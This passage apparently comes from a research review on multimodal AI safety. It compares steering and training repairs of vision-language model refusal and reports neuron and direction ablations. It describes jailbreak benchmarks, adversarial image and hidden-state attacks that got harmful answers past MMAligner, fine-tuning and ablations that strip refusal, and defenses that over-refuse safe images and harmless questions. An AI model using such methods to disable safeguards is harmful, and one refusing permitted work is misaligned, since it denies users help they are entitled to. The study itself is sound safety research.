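D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, which trains a classifier on the model's hidden states and substitutes a fixed refusal when it detects something unsafe. SASA learned from multimodal examples that included jailbreaks. The comparison is between steering and a trained detector, because SASA doesn't train image representations to match text.

The table gives averages over five models, or four for videos. Every column except the last shows refusal rates, in percent.

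| Method | Safe images (ViSU) | Harmful images (ViSU) | HADES | MM-SafetyBench | Videos | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.2 | 13.3 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 22.1 | 48.6 |
| ECSO | 0.3 | 21.7 | 48.2 | 37.4 | 30.8 | 48.6 |
| AdaSteer | 0.2 | 15.0 | 44.9 | 47.7 | 40.9 | 48.7 |
| MARS | 4.3 | 62.3 | 88.2 | 66.4 | 61.9 | 46.1 |
| SASA | 21.5 | 59.9 | 97.8 | 99.3 | 73.5 | 41.8 |

SASA leads by a wide margin on MM-SafetyBench, which resembles the jailbreaks it learned from. It also leads on HADES in all five models, but by less than 3 points in four of them.

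On ViSU, SASA and MARS produce similar average refusal rates for harmful images, but the results vary widely between models. With SASA, Gemma 3 refused 90% of the harmful images but also 71% of the safe ones. Qwen3-VL refused only 20% of the harmful images with SASA, compared with 79% with MARS. MARS produced the larger gap between refusal rates for harmful and safe images in four of the five models, and SASA led by one point in the fifth, Qwen3.5. However, InternVL 3.5 refused fewer safe images with SASA (4.9%) than with MARS (10.3%).

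A trained detector can therefore be very accurate on the kind of attack it was trained on and unreliable on other kinds. It can also reduce performance in ordinary use. SASA lowered MMMU scores by 10 points for InternVL and 20 points for Qwen3.5. MARS's one large loss was 12.6 points, also in Qwen3.5.

ECSO and AdaSteer rarely harmed ordinary performance, largely because they intervened less. D'Incà and colleagues attribute ECSO's weakness to its self-check, which leaves out the image and so can miss harm that appears only there. On HADES, however, ECSO raised Molmo2's refusal rate from 17% to 73%.

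### Why the two rankings differ

The two papers' steering results are surprisingly close on MM-SafetyBench, the only benchmark both used. MARS raised average refusal from 36% to 66%, and the simplified CMRM raised it from 38% to 62%. The papers differ more on the drawbacks of steering and on what training can achieve.

A plausible reason MARS does less damage than the rebuilt CMRM is that it steers only some requests, while CMRM shifts every token of every request by the same amount, including exam questions about harmless pictures. MARS also did serious damage when its safeguards were removed. Yang and colleagues likewise credit a gate and a calibration step for images for the low over-refusal in *Steering to Say No*.

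The difference in models could also contribute, since the two papers have none in common. MARS's main tests used newer models, which D'Incà and colleagues found refuse most openly harmful requests. Such models have more refusal behavior for a text refusal direction to extend to images. But stronger text refusal didn't reliably help the simplified CMRM, which added 45 points in LLaVA-NeXT and only 2 in Llama.

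The trained methods had an advantage on MM-SafetyBench. MMAligner was trained on 200 samples from that benchmark and SASA was trained on jailbreaks, so it isn't surprising that both refuse over 99% of the benchmark's requests. MMAligner also refuses nearly all the VLGuard prompts, which is better evidence that it generalizes because it wasn't trained on them. SASA's results on ViSU show that trained methods don't always generalize so well.

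Each paper's own method also comes out ahead overall. Researchers know how to get the best from a method they designed and have less reason to tune a rival carefully. This can make a large difference. ShiftDC narrowly beat AdaShield on LLaVA in Zou and colleagues' tests, but lost by 53 points in MMAligner's.

Neither comparison includes TGA, the training method that tests text transfer most directly. *MMAligner* mentions TGA in its summary of earlier methods but not in its results. Xu and colleagues found that TGA was safer than LLaVA-1.5 even when it answered without retrieved text. This makes it less likely that the retrieved text explains the whole improvement, but it doesn't show whether TGA is better than steering.

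Steering and training can also be combined. Yang and colleagues report that adding their method, ReGap, to existing defenses improved them by up to 18.2%.

### More refusals, but messier ones

Suresh and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving every version of a model the same 900 harmless questions that can't be answered from the image. They tested steering, ordinary fine-tuning, and three methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers (DPO, ORPO and SimPO). The table shows the percentage of questions each version declined to answer.

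| Model | Unmodified | Steering | SimPO | DPO | ORPO | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 21.9 | 20.0 | 40.4 | 83.9 | 87.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 31.0 | 27.7 | 31.1 | 87.3 | 90.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 39.9 | 38.9 | 88.7 | 94.2 | 94.9 |

Fine-tuning and ORPO did much better than steering, but results varied widely between training methods. SimPO did slightly worse than steering in all three models, and DPO barely beat it in InternVL3-8B.

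The highest refusal rates also overstate how well the models learned to decline. With an added instruction to refuse when the image lacks evidence, InternVL3-2B refused almost every question after either fine-tuning or ORPO. Yet under one prompt or the other, about 31% of its responses after fine-tuning and 33% after ORPO combined refusal language with an attempt to answer. A safety test based only on detecting apologies would miss the attempted answer, which matters more than the apology when the request is harmful.

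Like the steered models, the trained ones never refused simple requests to describe an image, and their MMMU scores changed by about 2 points at most. The comparison doesn't show how training would affect responses to harmful requests, because recognizing missing evidence differs from recognizing harm.

How much a defense reduces performance on harmless requests also depends on how it works. A written prompt is the easiest defense to install, but Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield's prompt moves the hidden states of both safe and unsafe requests towards the unsafe side. In effect, it acts like steering applied to every request. AdaShield lowered LLaVA's MM-Vet score from 30.5 to 27.2 and Qwen-VL's from 40.9 to 29.1, far more than ShiftDC did.

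### Data, computing and access

The practical differences between methods don't follow a simple split between steering and training.

| Method | Main data | Preparation | Extra work per request |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 200 harmful and 200 harmless text prompts, plus plain-colored images | Running the model on the examples | Almost none |
| CMRM, fixed vector | Requests with and without a blank image | Running the model on the examples | Almost none |
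| ShiftDC | Safe and unsafe requests | Running the model on the examples | Two runs, one to write a caption |
| MMAligner | 200 matched pairs | About 0.1 GPU hours of training | None |
| ReGap | The developer's usual image-caption data | Repeating the captioning stage and the training after it | None |
| TGA | Over a million training examples and a store of texts | Training the vision-language model | None without retrieval |

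MMAligner takes so little compute to train that compute is hardly a reason to prefer steering. DREAM took 6.3 GPU hours in the same tests, and even that is modest for a developer. A better reason is data, since MARS needs no harmful images, while MMAligner needs labeled ones. ReGap and TGA also avoid labeled harmful images, but a developer has to apply them while building the model.

Delay is a bigger problem for methods that make the model write extra text. In *MMAligner*'s measurements, ECSO added about 7 seconds per request and AdaShield about 0.004 seconds. The paper gives no times for the steering methods. Zou and colleagues found that ShiftDC adds less time than ECSO, because only one of its two extra runs has to generate text. D'Incà and colleagues report that models with MARS run at about their original speed.

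Both repairs require access to the model's internals, so a company that only rents a closed model can't apply either one. Anyone with an open model's weights can leave out a steering step, but they can also weaken trained refusal by training the model further. In a test of further fine-tuning, MMAligner's models kept an 83% refusal rate, compared with 44% for ordinary safety fine-tuning and 40% for the stock-refusal recipe. The test didn't include a steering method.

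The MMAligner paper also tests its method against attackers with full knowledge of how it works. Altering images to lower the refusal score produced harmful answers to at most 5% of requests in any model. Attackers who could change the hidden states directly had success rates of up to 30%.

Every rate in these attacks is a multiple of 5%, so each model may have faced as few as 20 requests. The image attack also used only 10 optimization steps. ASTRA did much worse on Qwen2-VL when its own researchers attacked it, but the attacks and models differed too much to show that training is the reason.

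## Causal tests of whether refusal is re-routed or newly built

Two repaired models can refuse the same harmful images for different reasons, so researchers can't tell from refusal rates alone whether a repair re-routed image requests to an existing refusal mechanism or built a new one. To find out, they have to change one part of a model and see whether its refusals change. Most published tests of this kind used unrepaired models. These results narrow down what steering and training could be doing by showing which parts of a vision-language model can make it refuse an image request and which parts it needs to refuse one.

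### What would count as evidence

Four kinds of test bear on the answer.

| Test | Result that favors re-routing | Result that favors a new mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Add a refusal direction taken from text to image requests | The model refuses, especially when the image is harmful | The direction has no effect on image requests |
| Remove the components behind text refusal | Refusals of images fall about as much as refusals of text | Refusals of images survive |
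| Search for components that matter only for images | They only pass information to the text components | They cause refusal without the text components |
| Restrict which weights training can change | Changing the projector is enough | The backbone has to change too |

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for refusal, and removing components tests whether they are necessary. If adding a direction makes the model refuse, this shows that the direction can trigger refusal, but not that the model can detect harmful content in an image.

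### Pushing harmless image requests towards refusal

*MMAligner* reports a well-controlled test of whether moving hidden states along the text refusal direction is enough to cause refusal. For each of four models, the researchers shifted the hidden states of 50 harmless image requests at one layer. They used the same distance for every shift, whether along the text refusal direction, opposite to it, or at right angles to it. The table shows how many requests the models then refused.

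| Push | LLaVA-1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT | Qwen2.5-VL | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards refusal | 78% | 68% | 92% | 82% |
| Opposite | 6% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| At right angles | 4% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The high figures in the top row are partly a result of the experiment's design. The researchers set the size of the disturbance to the median distance to the refusal boundary for images, so the model should refuse at least half of such requests. The difference between the rows shows that a disturbance of this size doesn't cause many refusals unless it points in the right direction.

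LLaVA-NeXT's 18% is higher than it should be. The paper describes the control results as close to the model's normal rate, but in a separate check the unmodified model refused no harmless image requests. The judge also counted bare descriptions as refusals, and LLaVA-NeXT often gives those, so some of the nine "refusals" may have been descriptions.

The right-angle push is also a fairly weak control. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and moving it along an arbitrary one may have little effect on any behavior. A vector that changes some other behavior, such as the language of the answer, would have been a stronger control.

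As in the boundary estimate, every request was harmless, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model detects harm. The steering experiments by D'Incà and colleagues come closer to testing this. At most layers, the same text direction made models refuse harmful images more often than safe ones, so the difference must have come from the images' hidden states.

### Why a push can mislead

Even a selective effect wouldn't prove that a model normally refuses by this route. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains the problem with a tiny network that has three hidden units. The network copies its input into units 1 and 3, while unit 2 is always zero. Unit 1 has no connection to the output. Suppose the output is twice unit 2 plus unit 3:

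| Case | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input is 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input is 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input is 1, after the change | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

In the last row, a researcher has set the sum of units 1 and 2 in the first case to its value in the second. This raises the sum from 1 to 5 by adding 2 to each unit. The output becomes 5 because the change activates a unit that normally does nothing. The result makes it look as if the network had been using this sum all along, when it had used only unit 3.

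The researcher can expose the illusion by dropping unit 1, which can't affect the output. This leaves only unit 2, which is zero in both original cases, so copying its value changes nothing.

The evidence that models normally rely on the refusal direction to refuse is stronger for text than for images. When Arditi and colleagues removed the direction from text models, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests. The same kind of removal test is needed to show whether refusal of images also depends on it.

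### Finding the neurons behind refusal

Li and colleagues ran one on the ten models from their crossed benchmark. They looked for individual neurons, meaning single numbers inside a layer's feed-forward or attention part. A model has about a million candidates, so the search narrows them down:

1. Give the model 900 harmful and 900 harmless text requests. Keep the harmful ones it refuses and the harmless ones it answers.
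2. Train a simple classifier at each layer to tell these groups apart, and shortlist the neurons that differ most between them. This leaves about 2,000, and the 500 strongest go on to the next step.
3. Run harmful requests with one neuron held at its average value for harmless requests. Confirm the neuron if the chance of starting a refusal falls significantly more than it does for 300 control neurons.
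4. Keep the confirmed neurons at their harmless averages and repeat the search, for three rounds in all.

The repetition matters because other neurons can take over when one stops working. In Qwen2.5-VL, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

Li and colleagues then repeated the search with images, pairing 2,417 harmful and 2,417 safe ones with the neutral instruction from the crossed benchmark. This search covered one more type of component than the text search, so it had more chances to find something.

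Each model had between 48 and 130 text neurons, about 0.01% of the total, but only 0 to 9 image neurons. The text neurons were mostly in the feed-forward parts of the middle layers. Fu and colleagues got a similar result with a cruder method. In LLaVA-OneVision, attacks succeeded much more often when they disabled the feed-forward parts of layers 16 to 18 than when they disabled selective attention in the same layers.

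### Removing the text neurons

Li and colleagues tested whether refusal depends on these neurons by holding all of a model's text neurons at their harmless averages at once. The table shows the change in refusal rate in percentage points. "Harmful words" is the average over eight conditions that pair an openly harmful question with different images or none. "Harmful picture" is a picture of a harmful scene with the neutral instruction.

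| Model | Text neurons | Harmful words: refused | Change | Harmful picture: refused | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 105 | 84.8% | −72.0 | 62.1% | −24.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48 | 93.0% | −87.0 | 56.3% | −26.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 92 | 98.3% | −11.1 | 89.2% | −14.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 73 | 97.0% | −27.0 | 88.7% | −25.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 100 | 98.3% | −8.0 | 93.4% | −32.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 130 | 97.9% | −40.0 | 50.8% | −9.2 |
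| InternVL3.5-8B | 82 | 88.3% | −43.1 | 57.8% | −13.6 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 77 | 89.3% | −48.9 | 55.4% | −24.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 123 | 98.4% | −26.7 | 89.1% | −26.4 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 51 | 72.5% | −65.0 | 10.4% | +0.2 |

On average, refusal fell by 43 points for harmful words and 20 points for harmful pictures. The researchers had found these neurons using text alone, so the effect on refusal of pictures is good evidence that the two kinds of refusal share components. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models with MMLU results.

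The effect varied widely between models. Removing the neurons eliminated 85% to 94% of refusals of harmful words in Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3-VL-2B and GLM. These models give the clearest test because they had little text refusal left that could also apply to images. GLM refused too few pictures to be informative. In the other two, removing the neurons eliminated only 39% and 47% of refusals of harmful pictures, so more than half remained without the neurons responsible for most text refusal.

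Some of the surviving refusals may not come from a refusal mechanism, which would weaken this apparent evidence for a separate image mechanism. The judge counted generic non-answers and bare warnings as refusals, and a model that has to list the steps of an activity in a picture can easily produce a harmless non-answer even without its refusal neurons.

By contrast, in four other models (Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-32B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma), the removal eliminated at least as large a share of picture refusals as of text refusals. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell 8 points on harmful text and 33 on harmful pictures. This may be because openly harmful text lies far past the refusal boundary and stays there even when the signal weakens, while harmful pictures lie closer and fall back across it. A small effect on text is therefore poor evidence that these neurons are unimportant.

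### The search for image neurons

Removing the few image neurons had inconsistent effects. Refusal fell by 3 to 40 points on held-out pictures from the collection used to find the neurons. On new pictures of harmful scenes, the change ranged from a 7-point fall to a 24-point rise. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing the only image neuron cut refusal by 40 points on the held-out pictures but raised it by 7 points on the new ones.

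That neuron probably responded to some feature of the collection, since one dataset supplied 82.5% of the harmful pictures. A repair might accidentally build a similar new detector that recognizes how certain harmful pictures look and fails on others.

More neurons may matter for images than the few the search confirmed. Gemma refused more than 90% of the harmful pictures in the search, by the phrase-list measure, yet the search confirmed no image neurons in Gemma. It also confirmed none in GLM, but GLM refused so few pictures that there was hardly any refusal to trace.

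The count is also doubtful for a more general reason. Removing the text neurons together reduced picture refusals in nine of the ten models, so at least some of those neurons matter for pictures. The search using pictures should have found them, but confirmed at most nine neurons of any kind per model. It must have missed many that matter jointly, perhaps because each has too small an effect alone. It also examined only the backbone, and only at the last token.

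*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared text and image versions of ordinary tasks, such as counting words in a list and counting objects in a picture. The two versions used largely different components. Swapping the components that handle the question and generate the answer between versions caused little loss in performance, which suggests that different components can do the same job. Swapping the components that process the image or text data lowered performance.

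If refusal works in the same way, a model would need separate components to interpret images, but the later stages for image requests would be interchangeable with those for text. Finding separate components would then not be enough to show that the model judges harm separately in images.

The same study also fed the hidden states of image tokens from later layers back into earlier ones. This closed about a third of the accuracy gap between images and text. One interpretation is that image information becomes usable too late for some of the layers that depend on it, which would fit the delayed refusal signal that Jiang and colleagues measured for indirect requests.

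### Five directions for text and fifty for images?

Refusal might also depend on patterns spread across many neurons. Li and colleagues therefore looked for the directions in hidden states that best separate harmful from harmless requests. They removed the strongest k directions from one layer and counted refusals by matching responses against a list of phrases. They concluded that about five directions capture text safety and that visual safety needs at least 50.

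The detailed results for Qwen2.5-VL, which include random directions as a control, give much weaker support for these numbers. The table shows changes in refusal rate, in percentage points.

| Directions removed | Text | Text, random | Images | Images, random | Images, beyond random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −30 | −5 | −25 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −33 | −11 | −22 |
| 10 | −6 | −1 | −40 | −13 | −27 |
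| 50 | −6 | −3 | −53 | −25 | −28 |
| 100 | −7 | −3 | −43 | −16 | −27 |

Removing fifty directions instead of one increases the effect on images from 30 points to 53, mostly because removing more directions does more damage even when they are random. After subtracting the effect of removing the same number of random directions, the effect is 25 points with one direction and 28 with fifty.

The drop in text refusal levels off at only 5 points once five directions are removed, so these directions can hardly account for most of the model's text safety. Arditi and colleagues got a much larger effect by removing one direction, but they removed it at every layer. After removal at a single layer, later layers may be able to rebuild the signal.

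Results from other models fit the conclusion better. In GLM, removing five text directions cut refusal by 48 points, and removing fifty cut it by only 4 more. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the effect on images grew from 7 points with five directions to 42 with fifty. But these models had no random controls, so it's unclear how much of the growth is related to safety. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the complexity of visual safety from the complexity of images in general.

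### "Intact but bypassed", or missing?

*MMAligner* concludes that the safety mechanism is "intact but bypassed" for images rather than missing, whereas Li and colleagues find no comparable mechanism for images. They expect that better safety will require training signals applied directly to visual representations, because text safety won't spread to images by itself.

In practice, MMAligner is close to what Li and colleagues recommend, because it applies its losses to the hidden states of image requests. They differ on whether those requests only have to reach a mechanism that already exists.

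The answer may depend partly on the kind of image. Many requests in *MMAligner* have a harmful phrase written at the bottom of the picture, and once the model has read it, the task is much like handling a text request. The neuron experiments on image-only harm used scenes without a written request, so the model had to infer the harm. All ten models refused rendered text more often than such scenes. An existing mechanism for refusing text could work well on written words but poorly on scenes.

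This explanation resolves only part of the conflict. The text neurons also contributed to refusals of scenes, so the text mechanism isn't limited to images with words. And models often comply with written phrases they can read, so readable words don't always trigger the mechanism.

Qwen2.5-VL 7B appears in both studies, and its results are compatible. Steering its hidden states along the text direction made it refuse 92% of harmless image requests, while removing the text neurons eliminated only 39% of its refusals of harmful scenes. The text mechanism seems able to trigger refusal for images in general, but to account for only part of the refusals the model produces without steering.

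Li and colleagues report the neutral-instruction test only for scenes. Removing the text neurons and then running the test on rendered text would show how much the kind of image matters. If the kind of image explains the disagreement, refusals of rendered text should fall about as far as refusals of plain text.

### What steering can and can't build

Because steering leaves the weights unchanged, it has to re-use the last part of the existing refusal mechanism. But it may trigger a refusal without the model recognizing any harm.

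Experiments with harmless questions show how easily this can happen. Gupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Safety Overrides Vision*, told three models to abstain when an answer was uncertain or not visible in the image. Qwen3-VL then declined 28% to 56% of ordinary visual questions, depending on the dataset, after declining none without the instruction. (The paper labels 0.28 and 0.56 as percentages, but with 2,000 questions per dataset they must be fractions.)

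The models were still using the image when they abstained, since corrupting it changed the score of the first word in those answers. Gupta and Chakraborty computed a refusal direction from the difference between abstentions and answers, and found that suppressing refusal-related representations restored answers based on the image. In these cases there was no harm to detect, and a cautious instruction was enough to activate the representations that produce a refusal.

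Steering methods differ in how much of the decision to refuse they leave to the model. Subtracting the shift caused by an image corrects the request's representation and leaves the later layers to determine whether the model refuses. Adding a refusal direction determines much of that outcome directly. MARS falls in between because its gate uses a score from the model's own hidden states.

### What training can and can't build

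The projector-only baseline in *MMAligner* kept the backbone frozen, so the backbone couldn't learn a new way to refuse, and the restored refusals had to use abilities it already had. This is evidence for re-routing, but only for the refusals that training the projector restored.

The projector might still have learned to turn certain pictures into tokens that act like an instruction to refuse, because the training rewarded a stock refusal for harmful images. In that case, the projector would contain a new detector connected to the old refusal output.

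LLaVA's projector makes this harder because it processes each image token separately and never receives the user's words. But the encoder has already combined information from across the image, so a single token may carry enough to support a shortcut. Llama connects image and text through a larger set of attention layers, which leaves more room for a shortcut.

MMAligner also changes the backbone by adding small matrices, but its loss is applied at a single layer, so it does not train any later layers. In LLaVA-1.5, the last nine layers must therefore produce the new refusals with their original weights. In LLaVA-NeXT, this is true of only the last three layers.

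The earlier layers could still have learned something new. A low-rank update is small, but even the smallest one can act as a detector:

W ← W + b aᵀ

A rank-one update changes a weight matrix W to W + baᵀ, where a and b are vectors. For an input x, this adds (a·x)b to the output. Suppose a responds to typed words on a plain background and b is the refusal direction. An image with such words might have a·x = 5, so the layer adds five times the refusal direction. For an ordinary photo with a·x = 0, the layer adds nothing. The model now refuses images because of how they look, even though the update has the lowest possible rank.

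The small dataset is better evidence for re-use. Two hundred pairs can't teach a model everything that makes a request harmful, yet the trained models refused most harmful requests from benchmarks outside the training data. They probably relied on knowledge of harm they already had. This suggests re-routing but doesn't prove it, because that knowledge could reach the refusal output through a newly learned connection that bypasses the text detector.

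*Safety Mirage* (2025) found that safety fine-tuning can teach a model a shortcut, tying its decision to refuse to incidental words in the request. Some words then make it refuse harmless questions, while others help harmful ones get through. The study examined training on written safe responses, which MMAligner doesn't use. But MMAligner's labels also mark which images the model should refuse, so the model could learn a similar shortcut from them.

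Shayegani and colleagues show that refusal learned for one answer format may not carry over to another, even when the image and question stay the same. They trained only the backbone of Qwen3-VL-8B and varied whether the refusal examples asked for an answer in words or for a point or box on the image. The table gives refusal rates for harmful requests on one benchmark.

| Refusal examples in training | Answer in words | Point or box |
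|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.0% | 9.7% |
| Answers in words only | 86.5% | 1.8% |
| Points and boxes only | 95.6% | 94.2% |

Refusal carried over from points and boxes to answers in words, but not the reverse. The training data also included ordinary requests for points and boxes, which may have taught the model to comply when asked for that format. These results concern the form of the answer rather than the difference between text and images, but they show that strengthening refusal in the backbone doesn't automatically strengthen it everywhere, even if some components are shared.

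### Removing text refusal after alignment training

The most direct test would be to remove the components behind text refusal from a model trained by representation alignment. No published study appears to have done this. Li and colleagues tested only released models, without activation steering or representation alignment.

The closest experiment is a robustness test in *MMAligner*. The researchers shifted the trained models' activations for harmful image requests back along the text refusal direction, at the layer where they had applied the training loss. Each model still refused between 55% and 85% of the requests. If the new refusals had depended entirely on that direction at that layer, a large enough shift should have ended them.

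It is too early to conclude that training built a second mechanism. Joad and colleagues found that text refusal itself involves more than one direction, and the paper doesn't report how often ordinary text refusals persist under the same push. The description of the method is also puzzling, because the researchers chose the smallest push that ended a refusal, yet most refusals didn't end. Perhaps no push in the range they tried was enough.

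*Compositional Unalignment* studied models after ordinary safety training. It found that weakening refusal of openly harmful text also weakened refusal of harm that arises only from combining an image with text, and vice versa. The two kinds of refusal therefore aren't independent, but this result could occur even if they shared only the final output.

A better test would identify the refusal neurons on text before alignment training, then hold their activations at their averages on harmless prompts after training. If refusals of both images and text fell, image refusal would depend on the neurons already used for text. If only text refusals fell, training would have built another route for images. Doing the same to an equal number of random neurons would show how much of the fall came from general damage.

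The researchers would also have to intervene on the components that detect harm. Reading harmfulness from the hidden states wouldn't be enough, because information can be present in a model without affecting what it does, at least at the places where researchers can read it. Zhang (2026), in *Encoded but Disconnected*, examined three models' wrong answers to yes-or-no questions about objects in pictures. In 68% to 91% of these errors, the correct answer was readable in the middle layers. Yet when Zhang replaced the hidden state at one layer and position with one from a question that had the opposite answer, at most 1 in 50 answers became correct.

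Qwen2.5-VL 7B would be a good model to start with. Both the neuron study and *MMAligner* used it, its alignment training takes only minutes, and its known text neurons account for about 85% of its refusals of openly harmful questions.
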